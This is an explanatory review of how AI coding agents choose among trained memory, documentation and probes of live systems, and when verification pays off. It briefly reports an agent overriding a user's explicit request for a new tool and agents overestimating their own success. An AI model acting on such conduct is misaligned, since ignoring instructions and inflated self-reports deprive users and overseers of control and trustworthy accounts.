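# Should AI Agents Trust Their Memory, the Documentation or the Running System?

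## Memory, documentation and the running system as evidence

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task set by a person. It runs shell commands, edits files, queries databases and searches the web. To do this, it needs facts about the systems it works with, such as which version of a library a project uses, what a function returns or which folder holds the logs. The agent can recall such a fact from training, read what someone wrote about the system, or query the system itself. These methods fail in different ways and often give different answers.

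In a hypothetical case, an agent maintains a nightly job that uses a library function called `fetch` to get reports from a server that takes about 20 seconds to respond. If `fetch` waits long enough by default, the agent can leave the code alone; if not, it must set a longer timeout. The agent recalls a default of 30 seconds, which was right for an old release. The library's online manual gives 60, which is right for the newest. The installed release came out between those two and stops waiting after 10. Because 30 and 60 are both longer than 20, an agent that consulted both sources might take them as confirmation that the default is long enough. If it then left the code alone, the job would fail every night.

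### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works through a task. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* similarly describes a model using tools in a loop, and adds that the agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step to judge its progress.

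Whatever the model learns during a task reaches it as text in the prompt. A page of the manual and the output of a live query can even come through the same tool. In Bolin's example, the shell prints a README file, but the next call could import the library and print the default timeout. Both results are tool returns, the text or data that a call produces, and the model has to work out from the command what kind of evidence each one is. Recalling a value from memory needs no tool call, so it takes the least work, but it is also the hardest to audit because it leaves no entry in the log of tool calls.

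Researchers call tying a model's output to the state of the world "grounding", and two papers brought the idea into work on agents. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot. A language model scored how useful each skill would be for a request, a second model estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the present scene, and the robot used the skill with the highest product of the two scores. Across 101 instructions, 84% of its plans were sound, against 67% without the second score. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate written reasoning with actions such as Wikipedia searches, reading each result before reasoning further. In a sample of failures on multi-step questions, invented facts accounted for 56% when the model reasoned from memory alone and none when it could search. Yet searching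 scored slightly lower overall (27.4% against 29.4%), and the best method, at 35.1%, searched first and fell back on memory when the search failed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed why ReAct helped on household planning tasks, crediting the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems. That criticism does not address the results on factual lookup.

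### Parametric memory

Parametric memory is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights. It includes nothing from after the training cutoff, the date when the training data end. Vendors publish these dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model page from September 2026, defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *Models overview* gave June 2026 for all four models in the company's November range, so none of them can recall a library release from October. Cheaper models can have much earlier cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5, still on offer in September 2026, had a cutoff of February 2025.

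A single date is a poor description of where a model's knowledge ends. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the point at which the answers got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI's declared cutoff was July 2024 and the model, when asked, gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had a partial drop in February 2023 and a near-total one in December 2024, and it refused almost half the questions about the period between them. These were 2025 models and the questions concerned news, so the dates are weak evidence of what a current model knows about a software library. Still, asking a model for its cutoff seems to be a poor way to learn where its knowledge ends.

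The training data is part of the explanation. *Dated Data* (2024) compared models' reported cutoffs with the dates at which their knowledge of particular resources, such as Wikipedia, peaked, and often found large gaps. These arose partly because duplicate documents were hard to remove and partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old text.

Old text causes a second problem that a later cutoff does not fix. Training data include code written for many versions of the same library, and training compresses all of it into one set of weights with no mechanism for keeping the versions apart. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, comparing functions that stayed the same across versions with functions that appeared, vanished or changed. Even the strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored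 5 to 10 points lower on the second group. Some of the errors were "anachronistic", meaning the call would have been correct for a different version. Telling the model which version the project used made no measurable difference. The test allowed no tools or extended reasoning, so it measured recall rather than the performance of a whole agent.

Cipollone and colleagues defend that choice with an argument that also matters for agents. An agent writing a file produces hundreds of library calls in one pass and looks something up only where it recognises a gap in its knowledge. A model that has mixed up two versions doesn't notice that it needs to check, and the outdated call often still runs. In the timeout case, a call to `fetch` with no timeout argument is valid in all three releases and passes every static check, so the agent gets no sign that 30 might be wrong.

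### Documentation

Documentation here means any written account of a system, including manuals, API references (lists of the functions a library offers to other programs), code comments, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of each session. All of these go stale, meaning that a later change makes something that was once correct false. Stale documentation doesn't produce a crash or an error message the way broken code usually does.

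In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) searched README files and wikis for names that had disappeared from the code. Of the most popular projects on GitHub, 28.9% had at least one such reference at the time, and 82.3% had had one at some point. The references had typically been out of date for years before a maintainer fixed them. The method finds only vanished names, so it would miss a default still documented as 30 seconds after the code changed it to 10.

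More recent evidence comes from the Linux kernel, which has far more maintainers than most projects. In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found 869 references in the kernel's comments to functions that no longer existed. That is a small share of the roughly 83,000 mentions of function-like names in those comments, but some were very old. One comment from January 2010 explains an early exit by naming a function that a developer removed that April. The comment and the exit both stayed, so an agent that trusted the comment would be reasoning about a branch that the program could no longer reach.

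Other documentation was wrong from the start or left something out. In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) found that a text function in Apache's commons-lang, a widely used Java library, was documented as ignoring capitalization when the code did not. The mismatch was probably due to a copy-and-paste error. Cipollone and colleagues noticed that `torch.Size`, part of the PyTorch library since its earliest releases, was missing from the official documentation until July 2024. An agent that assumed the documentation was complete would have wrongly concluded for years that `torch.Size` did not exist.

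In the remaining failure, the manual is correct but covers a different release from the one the project uses. The 60-second figure in the timeout case is true of the newest release, and a web search tends to find the newest manual regardless of which release the project runs. Large projects often stay on older versions deliberately because upgrading takes a lot of work.

Agents seem to read documentation often but rarely check it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that 238 of 380 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used documentation at least once, but the traces from all the agents studied showed no separate step for checking what the agent had read. The paper suggests that agents may run the project's tests instead, which takes less work. That works when a test covers the fact in question, but many projects would leave out a test that has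 to wait for a timeout, because it is slow.

### The running system

The running system is the actual code, installed packages, data and services as they are when the agent checks. To consult it, an agent uses a probe, an action meant to find out the system's state or behavior rather than to advance the task. In the timeout case, the agent could have Python print the signature of the installed `fetch`, including its default timeout, or it could call `fetch` against a test server that never answers and time the call. The timed call is slower, but it would also reflect a configuration file that overrides the default, which the signature would not show.

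The running system is the best evidence of the three for a question about present behaviour, provided that the agent probes the right system and reads the result correctly. A machine can hold several Python installations, and the one that opens in the agent's shell may not be the one that runs the nightly job. Anthropic met a simple version of this problem while building a coding agent. The model made mistakes with tools that took relative file paths once the agent had moved out of the project's root directory. Requiring absolute paths fixed it. To avoid the same problem when compiling their benchmark's reference data, Cipollone and colleagues installed each library version in its own environment before extracting its functions.

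A probe can also return an old answer. A long-running process keeps the code it loaded at startup, so it may not reflect an upgrade on disk, and a cached status page can describe the service as it was an hour ago. If the agent searches the wrong folder for the word "timeout", the empty result looks just like a finding that no timeout exists. In ReAct, searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, also describe tools that return false data and models that pass the wrong arguments or misread the output. So in a knowledge conflict between a tool's output and memory, the output can be wrong.

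A reading that was correct when the agent took it can become outdated. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) study agents whose beliefs about their environment become inaccurate during a long task. They argue that further reasoning alone cannot reliably correct those beliefs, because the missing evidence is outside the model. They distinguish states that change through the agent's own actions from states that can change independently. If the agent itself upgraded the library an hour ago, it can tell from its own history that the 10-second reading is no longer valid. If a colleague did the upgrade, the agent's history has no record of it, so the agent has to check again.

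### What the system does, what it is meant to do, and what the agent may do

Suppose the agent has probed the right installation and the default is 10 seconds. The probe shows what the system does now, but not whether the library's developers intended that default. More probes would not show this either, because a bug can produce the same result every time.

Three cases from Kiecker and colleagues show that either the code or the documentation can be wrong when the two disagree. In the Apache function the code was right, and the developers corrected one word of the documentation. In Bogus, a C# library for generating test data, the code was at fault. According to the documentation, it could generate random whole numbers across a certain range, but it crashed when the lower limit was very high. In RustQuant, a finance library, a function that sets a value returned the difference between the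 new value and the old one, which was deliberate but undocumented. Running the code exposed all three mismatches but could not show which side to change. That required knowing what was intended, and the evidence for this comes mostly from specifications, change logs and the people who maintain the code. Tests also provide some evidence, because they record what somebody expected. Anthropic similarly says of its own coding agents that automated tests help verify function, while human review remains crucial for checking that the code fits the wider requirements.

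Cipollone and colleagues faced the same division when deciding whether a function belonged to a library's public interface. Inspecting the installed package showed that a function existed, but only the official documentation showed that the maintainers meant outsiders to use it. They therefore counted a function as present only when it appeared in both.

Whether the agent is allowed to make a change is another question. It could set a 60-second timeout in its own job, raise the default in a configuration file that every team shares, or edit the installed library. All three would make the job work, and the operating system might permit all three. But a successful write to the shared file proves only that the agent was able to write there. The file's owner, or someone the owner has given that power, decides whether the agent may change it. A written policy can state that decision, but its authority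 comes from who issued it, so the same sentence in a log file or on a web page would not authorise the change.

Codex keeps permissions separate from ordinary facts about the machine. According to Bolin, the harness puts the working directory and the type of shell in a message with the user role, and the permissions in a message with the developer role, which ranks higher. The permissions cover which folders the agent may write to, what network access it has, and when it must ask the user before running a command. These limits apply only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, so an agent can't infer what its user would permit from the lack of a barrier there.

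## Deciding whether a belief needs checking before acting

An agent with permission to run a probe still has to decide whether the probe is worth running. The nightly job depends on the default timeout, the server's address, the report folder, the account that runs the job and dozens of smaller facts. Checking them all would take longer than the repair, and some probes can damage the system they query.

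### The value of information

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) set out the standard way to decide whether a check is worth running. The value of the information is the difference between the best result the agent can expect if it sees the outcome of the check first and the best it can expect if it decides now. The check is worth running only if that value outweighs the time and resources it takes. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the check showed, the value is zero, no matter how doubtful the belief is.

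If the agent in the timeout case plans to leave the code alone, reading the installed default is worthwhile, because finding that it is 10 seconds would make the agent set a longer timeout. If the agent instead plans to pass `fetch` an explicit timeout of 60 seconds, the default no longer affects the job and can go unchecked. Choosing an action that works whether or not a belief is true can take less work than checking the belief.

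A fact can also greatly affect the result without being worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces planning tasks in which a solver computes the value of learning each missing fact. In one task, an agent blends candy from ingredients, and its records list the wrong price for some of them. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the most profitable recipe, so the agent gains nothing by asking for it. Asking for the true price of maltose has some value because it changes the recipe.

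The same reasoning applies to questions for the user, because answering them takes time. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents weighed the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in answering it. Across four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best rules of the form "ask when confidence is below X", even though those rules used a hand-tuned X.

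Scoring a check by how much it reduces the planned action's expected loss on average is a mistake, even though a confirmation does make the action safer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this score is never positive. Suppose a belief has a 10% chance of being wrong, and acting on it when it is wrong causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 10. A check that gives the right verdict 95% of the time will confirm the belief in 86% of cases, which lowers the expected loss to about 0.58, and contradict it in the other 14%, which raises the expected loss to about 67.9. The average is 0.86 × 0.58 + 0.14 × 67.9, which is still 10.

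This is a general consequence of Bayes' rule. Averaged over the possible results of a check, the updated probabilities equal the original ones, so the expected loss of a fixed action stays the same, provided the check leaves the system unchanged. Subtracting the loss from running the check makes the score zero or less, so an agent that verified only when the score was positive would never verify anything. Checking can help once the agent is able to decline the action. If it can do so at a loss of 10 whenever the check contradicts the belief, the expected loss drops from 10 to 0.86 × 0.58 + 0.14 × 10, or 1.9, before counting the loss from the check.

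### Proceed, verify or abstain

The main example in Wang and colleagues' October 2026 paper is a shipping address. An agent has a sixty-day-old note of the address, which came from the user. Nothing contradicts it, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents, checking the address again is more trouble than a misdirected parcel would be. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to send the item if it can't. The note is identical in both cases, so an agent that relied only on a score based on the note's age, source and confidence would make the same decision in both, and be wrong in one.

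They then analyse the simplest version of the choice, with one doubtful belief and one available check. The quantities are:

- p, the probability that the belief is wrong
- θ, the loss from acting on the belief if it is wrong (acting on a correct belief costs nothing)
- κ, the cost of abstaining
- c, the cost of the check
- r, the check's reliability, meaning the probability that it gives the right verdict, which must be more than one half

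The check confirms the belief with probability π = (1 − p)r + p(1 − r). After a confirmation, the probability that the belief is wrong falls to p⁺ = p(1 − r)/π. After a contradiction, it rises to p⁻ = pr/(1 − π). The agent should pick whichever option has the lowest expected loss:

- proceed: θp
- abstain: κ
- verify, then proceed or abstain: c + π × min(θp⁺, κ) + (1 − π) × min(θp⁻, κ)

In Wang and colleagues' proposition, the best choice moves from proceeding to verifying to abstaining as θ rises and everything else stays fixed. Verifying can be worthwhile only when θ lies between κ/p⁻ and κ/p⁺. Below that range the agent would proceed even after a contradiction, and above it the agent would abstain even after a confirmation, so the check would be useless even if it took no resources. If the check takes too many resources, verifying is never the best choice, and the agent goes straight from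 proceeding to abstaining as θ rises.

For example, suppose the chance of error is still 10% and the check is still 95% reliable, with a loss of 1 for checking and 10 for abstaining. Then π is 0.86, p⁺ is about 0.0058 and p⁻ is about 0.68. When the result would change the decision, verifying has an expected loss of 1 + 0.005θ + 0.14 × 10, or 2.4 + 0.005θ. This is lower than the expected loss from proceeding (0.1θ) when θ is above about 25, and lower than the loss from abstaining (10) when θ is below 1,520.

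| Loss if the belief is wrong | Proceed | Verify first | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Proceed |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 10 | Verify |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.4 | 10 | Verify |
| 2,000 | 200 | 11 | 10 | Abstain |

Surprisingly, the agent should abstain without checking in the last row, where the stakes are highest. Even after a check with 95% reliability confirms the belief, a 0.58% chance of error remains. With 2,000 at stake, that is an expected loss of 11.6, more than the loss of 10 from abstaining. The agent would therefore abstain whatever the check showed, so there is no reason to run it. A perfectly reliable check would be worthwhile however high the stakes, as long as the loss from checking is less than (1 − p)κ, which is 9 here.

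The last row also assumes that the agent can run only one check. If it can run a second, independent check of the same quality after a first confirmation, the expected loss at θ = 2,000 is about 4.2, compared with 10. A planner that looks only one step ahead would miss this, because the first check can't change the decision by itself. The second check must be independent because rerunning a command in the wrong Python installation gives the same wrong answer.

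### The gate in practice

Wang and colleagues turned the analysis into AMV-Guard, a gate between the agent's plan and its tools. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, the gate lists the premises that the action rests on and estimates the probability that each is wrong. It then runs the check with the highest value, updates the probabilities and repeats. If no single check is worth running, it looks for a pair that is. On development data, the gate passed all safe actions with this lookahead and only 17% without it.

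The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent sends messages and changes phone settings. The agent first collected facts in memory. The researchers then secretly changed something in the simulated phone, or left it alone as a control, and in some cases made the checks noisy or unavailable. The agent then proposed an action from memory alone, and each policy decided what to do with it. The AMV-Static policy uses the same probabilities as AMV-Guard but doesn't revise its choice of checks as results come in.

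| Policy in Wang and colleagues' test | Harmful actions | An action went ahead | Mean cost of checks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| AMV-Static | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

Verifying everything still left a harmful-action rate of 23.7% because that policy ran the cheapest available checks first, then acted unless it had found a problem or had no way to check a premise. It did not assess whether a noisy confirmation was reliable enough for the action at hand. AMV-Guard made that assessment and could decline to act. Its static version also had no harmful actions, so choosing checks adaptively reduced cost by 34% but did not improve safety.

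AMV-Guard let an action go ahead in 44% of cases, which is less restrictive than it looks because only a third of the proposed actions were safe to begin with, and the gate passed all of them. In about 11% of cases, the agent revised a faulty action after the gate's feedback and the new one went ahead. In 32%, the feedback led the agent to finish without acting, for example because the task was already complete. The gate refused the remaining 24%. These refusals are the downside of letting no unsafe actions through, since a user with a legitimate request would have to find another way to get it done. Overall, the agent still completed about as many tasks as it did when it verified everything.

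The harmful rate of zero is less impressive than it looks. It excludes cases where the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong action from the start. With those included, 7.0% of runs caused harm. "Harmful" also covers some fairly mild outcomes. When the agent always proceeded, 68% of runs succeeded and 69% caused harm, so at least 37% did both.

The trade-off was worse in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where Wang and colleagues transferred only the core of the gate. Always verifying cut task success from 35.5% to 11%. With AMV-Guard, success fell to 28% and harmful actions fell from 19% to 7.9%. The margins of error are wide because there were only 100 tasks, but always verifying was clearly the wrong policy there.

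### Which belief to check first

Most actions rest on several beliefs, so the agent has to choose which to check. Wang and colleagues narrow the choice with three nested definitions. A relevant memory relates to the task, and a search of saved notes returns memories of this kind. An action-supporting memory is one that the action's correctness depends on. A critical memory is one where an error would materially change the loss. In the timeout case, a note about the library's license is only relevant, while a note about its default timeout also supports the plan to leave the code alone and is critical to it.

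Song and Cai rank beliefs with a simpler score. Their system, EnvProbe, adds up four signals for each belief:

- how important the belief is to the task as a whole
- how directly the next action depends on it
- how long ago the agent last verified it
- how uncertain the agent reports being about it

If the highest total exceeds a threshold and the agent has probes left, it probes the belief with that total and replans. Otherwise it continues with the task. Each probe takes a step that the agent could have used to act.

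The score's benefit came almost entirely from its first two signals, task importance and dependency, which describe the structure of the task. In a simulated world of tools that depend on one another, an agent using the full score ended with 43.1% of its beliefs correct, compared with 31.3% when it probed at fixed intervals. Removing task importance lowered accuracy to 27.1%, and removing dependency lowered it to 31.0%. Removing the time since the last check made little difference. Removing self-reported uncertainty raised accuracy to 48.8%, and using only the two structural signals gave the highest accuracy, 49.1%.

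Self-reported confidence made the agent worse at finding its own wrong beliefs. One reason is that an agent that probes only where it reports doubt will never catch a confident mistake. Removing the confidence signal, however, cut task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai attribute this to the competition between probing and acting, but that doesn't explain why a poor guide to errors should help the agent finish. In their two spatial worlds, with moving objects and changing routes, the structural signals alone beat the other methods on both belief accuracy and task success.

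These results all come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in three toy worlds where a probe always returns the truth. The low scores suggest that the agent struggled even with the best policy. In Wang and colleagues' ToolSandbox test, an adapted EnvProbe still let harmful actions through in 49% of cases. EnvProbe's score doesn't account for unreliable checks or include an option to decline.

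Stronger models are not obviously good at choosing what to check either. Tang and colleagues paired facts that changed the best plan with facts of the same form that didn't, such as the return times of two different vehicles. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of those that didn't. The tasks also show why a fixed ranking of what to check can fail. One vehicle's early return time mattered a lot to an agent that knew only the records, but hardly at all once it knew the other missing facts. A limit on ride length hardly mattered until the agent knew those other facts, and then it mattered a lot.

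### Giving the agent the odds

A model may be able to reason about what to do but lack the probabilities it needs. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) first estimate how likely the relevant beliefs are to be right, then put the estimates in the prompt and let the model decide what to do. They tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in three settings.

The first is a puzzle with three boxes, one of which contains a prize. Looking inside a box multiplies the eventual reward by a discount, and guessing ends the game. The best policy is to guess the most likely box if its probability is above the discount, and otherwise to look in that box. With the probabilities in its prompt, the model followed this policy in 94% of games, but in only 20% when its reasoning was switched off. Without the probabilities it followed the policy in 23% of games, which is a less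 fair comparison because nobody could play optimally without them. In one game with reasoning off, the discount was 0.2 and box B had a 68% chance of holding the prize, so the model should have guessed B immediately. Instead it looked in A and B, which reduced the possible reward to 4% of the prize, and then guessed C.

The second setting, a set of 1,000 obscure factual questions, is closer to an agent's choice between parametric memory and looking something up. A lookup raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but reduced the reward for a correct answer by 35% to 90%. Always looking up therefore earned slightly less than never doing so (0.213 against 0.226). The model earned 0.283 when it decided for itself and 0.293 with calibrated odds. The gain is small, and the penalty for a lookup is far larger than any an agent incurs by printing a function signature.

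In the third setting, the model had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could test its guesses one at a time or just run the code. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, it always ran a test first, whatever the penalties. Adding the estimated odds made it adapt, but the average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. A fixed policy of running the code first, using the same odds, did about as well at three of the four penalty levels. Explicit odds clearly help in a clean puzzle, but there is little evidence that they help much in ordinary work. Wang and colleagues' adaptation of the method to ToolSandbox ran very few checks and had a harmful rate of 63.6%, close to the rate with no gate.

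### The case against checking everything

The simplest objection to skipping these calculations and telling the agent to verify everything is that the checks can be expensive together, even if each one is usually cheap. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, analysed 4,644 runs on 24 coding tasks. Runs with the most redundant verification cost about 18 times as much as runs with none, and were no more successful. In the most extreme loop, an agent re-ran a test suite six times after it had passed. Agents that get stuck may check more, so the factor of 18 doesn't measure the effect of checking alone. But when Weinberger and Hozez varied the prompts directly, instructions to be certain made all six models in the main comparison re-verify facts they had already settled.

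*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found a more typical figure of 7% to 23% of a task's cost, depending on the agent and model. This was the combined share for retrieving code the agent had already seen, re-running identical tests with no new patch, and rewriting near-identical scripts. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also found that the most expensive runs had many more repeated file views and edits, and lower accuracy.

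Needless checks can also make answers worse. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on school-level maths questions with and without tools. On questions that a model usually got right unaided, access to tools lowered accuracy for most models. Gemini 3 dropped from 98% to 86%, and GPT-5.2 from 99% to 95%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the extra text in the prompt interferes with the model's reasoning. Some of the drop may be a statistical artefact, because they used the same unaided answers to sort questions into easy and hard and to set the baseline, and lucky answers tend not to repeat. On the hard questions, tools raised the frontier models' average accuracy from 16% to 46%, so the problem is using tools on questions the models can usually answer without them.

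Models do seem to call tools on the wrong questions. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without tools, yet often made none on questions it almost always got wrong. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of this to training that rewards only a correct final answer and so doesn't penalize unnecessary calls. When they added a reward for efficiency, tool use fell by 61–67% with no loss of accuracy.

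Telling an agent to check less is a crude way to reduce unnecessary checks. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told small and mid-sized open models that tools were expensive. The models then dropped necessary calls along with unnecessary ones, and in most cases lost the most accuracy on the hard tasks. A simple classifier reading a model's internal activations was much better at predicting whether the model needed a tool. Using it to steer the models cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. But the hard tasks included trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented people, which look unusual. A question about a default setting that has since changed looks ordinary, so it's less clear that the classifier would flag it.

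Weinberger and Hozez found a similar danger in their own remedy. On clear tasks, an instruction to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop did no measurable harm, and it reduced the amount of reasoning one model did. On a task with an ambiguous specification, the instruction led the agent to skip a requirements file in the repository, and three of five runs failed hidden tests that every run had passed without it. Howard's standard would lead us to expect this, because reading an unread requirements file can easily change the agent's next step, unlike re-running a passing test.

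### Where the probabilities and losses come from

The three-regime calculation depends on accurate inputs, and the agent's own estimate, the obvious source for the error probability, is a bad one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that reviewed completed solutions to 100 hard coding tasks greatly overestimated the success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same bias and concluded that such scores can rank cases but need recalibration before they can serve as probabilities. Both papers study confidence in actions or whole tasks, so the bias may differ for a single remembered fact.

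An overconfident agent skips checks that are worth making. If the agent in the worked example puts the chance of error at 1% when it is really 10%, it will proceed unchecked until an error costs about 167, instead of 25. When an error costs 150, it therefore accepts a true expected loss of 15, although checking would have reduced that to about 3. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale. When they gave the gate raw confidence scores, it ran no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases, almost as many as with no gate.

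A statistical model trained on past cases fixed this. It predicted errors from a memory's age, source, supporting and conflicting evidence, and stated confidence, and the harmful rate fell to zero. With a tenth of the training data, the harmful rate was 3.4%, and the gate also blocked 14% of safe actions. An agent in an unfamiliar repository has no such record of which beliefs turned out wrong. In Ding and colleagues' file-reading task, replacing their estimates with a flat "don't know" lowered the reward only from 0.269 to 0.251, while confidently wrong estimates lowered it to 0.203. An agent without good data is therefore probably better off using a vague prior than trusting its own confidence.

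The losses are harder still, because someone has to decide how bad a misdirected parcel or a failed nightly job is. In ToolSandbox, the researchers could fit most of the weights to simulated outcomes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that where no such signal exists, a person must supply the figures, and a poor choice changes when the agent acts or declines without warning. In the worked example, doubling the loss for abstaining from 10 to 20 raises the error loss at which the agent stops acting on a confirmed belief from 1,520 to 3,240. In a separate experiment, they changed only the size of the losses. AMV-Guard let no harmful actions through at the high setting, but at the medium setting it let them through in 64% of cases, no better than a version that ignored losses.

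Rough figures may still be enough for many decisions. In the worked example, verifying is the best choice over a sixtyfold range of losses, so an estimate to the nearest power of ten will often give the right answer. Near the boundary between two options, their expected losses are almost the same, so a small misjudgment there adds little to the expected loss. Serious errors come from inputs that are wrong by a large factor, such as tenfold overconfidence or a loss that nobody thought to include.

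A belief that the agent never lists is a worse problem, because the agent can't calculate whether it is worth checking. AMV-Guard found every critical premise when the tools resembled those in its training data. In an unfamiliar domain it missed about 8%, and the harmful rate rose from zero to 15%. Code contains many premises that are easy to miss. For example, a call to `fetch` with no timeout argument doesn't mention timeouts at all. AMV-Guard supplements the model's own list with rules, but these cover required arguments and known preconditions, so they could easily miss an optional argument that the agent left out.

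## Replacing outdated memory with current documentation

An agent that doubts its memory of a library can check the documentation. This works only if the agent opens the right page and then writes code that follows it, and agents often fail at one of these steps.

### Why models reach for old interfaces

Models learn a library mainly from code and tutorials that have accumulated over years. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes how this affected an agent using SharePoint Framework, a toolkit for extending SharePoint sites. The framework's developers were about to replace an old project generator, which many tutorials covered, with a new command-line tool. When testers asked the agent to set up a project, it ignored the new tool and wrote the old generator's command from memory. When they explicitly asked for the new tool, the agent concluded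 that they were being imprecise and used the old one. The new tool's name may have made this worse, because "SPFx CLI" could describe any command-line tool for the framework. Microsoft doesn't say how many times it ran the test, so the report doesn't establish how often this happens.

A later training cutoff does not guarantee that a model knows recent library releases well. GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 2025 is later than every release in LibEvoBench, a test of version knowledge by Cipollone and colleagues. The model's scores on functions that had changed between versions still fell towards the newest releases, while its scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to the smaller amount of code that existed for newer versions at the time of training. If they are right, relying on memory is nearly as risky for a release that came out just before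 the cutoff as for one that came out just after it.

### What LibEvoBench measures

LibEvoBench, from June 2026, gave thirteen models three kinds of task on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy:

- fill in a missing library call in real code from a project that pins an exact version
- name a function, given its module and a description with the name removed
- write out a function's full signature for a given version from memory

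A model needs to do well on both changed and unchanged functions to get a high overall score. For each version, the benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the score on unchanged functions (S) and the score on changed ones (E), B = 2SE/(S + E). It then averages B across versions and subtracts penalties equal to half the standard deviation of E across versions and half the rate of errors that would have been correct in another version. The top model, GPT-5.4, scored 92.0 on unchanged functions and 86.4 on changed ones, for a harmonic mean of about 89. Penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 brought it down to 86.0. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 35B, came last with 52.6.

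Cipollone and colleagues varied the information given to the model in the code-completion task. Adding a description of the missing function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but naming the version did not help.

The gain from the description is limited evidence for documentation because it doesn't show whether a model would follow a manual that contradicted its memory. The researchers had removed the function's name, its signature and any phrase that revealed a version. The remaining text mostly helped the model work out which function the code needed.

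Reasoning raised scores overall but did little to help models use the version number. On PyTorch functions that had changed, naming the version added 1.7 to 2.8 points with reasoning on, compared with −0.1 to 1.6 with it off. Cipollone and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool, but it never searched on any of 16,444 PyTorch prompts, each of which named the required version. This was probably partly because the instructions described the model as a code-completion assistant and told it to output only the missing text. An agent with less restrictive instructions might search more often.

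When models picked the wrong function, they tended to pick a common one that exists in most versions, rarely one found only in another version. The code could therefore run and still do the wrong thing. When they wrote signatures that had changed, 6% to 14% of the parameters typically came from another version. Default values, such as the one in the timeout case, are part of a signature, so an agent should be especially wary of relying on memory for them.

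### Documentation that contradicts memory

In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (April 2026), Ashik, Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on 270 changes to eight Python libraries. The changes came from releases after December 2023, and the models all had earlier training cutoffs. Of the changes, 45 removed or deprecated a function that had a recommended replacement, 128 modified an existing function, and 97 added a new one. The prompt asked for a short program using the updated function. One version included only a brief description of the change, and another added the function's documentation, with its signature, parameters and usage notes.

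Ashik and colleagues scored the programs in two stages. They first used GPT-5 mini to check whether each program had adopted the change at least in part. Its labels matched human labels for 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. They then ran the programs that passed, each in an environment with the release that introduced the change.

With only the description, 74.64% of programs adopted the change, and 42.55% of those ran. With the documentation, 92.87% adopted it and 66.36% of those ran. These averages give each kind of change equal weight. Across all 2,970 programs in each condition, the share that both adopted the change and ran rose from 34% to 58%.

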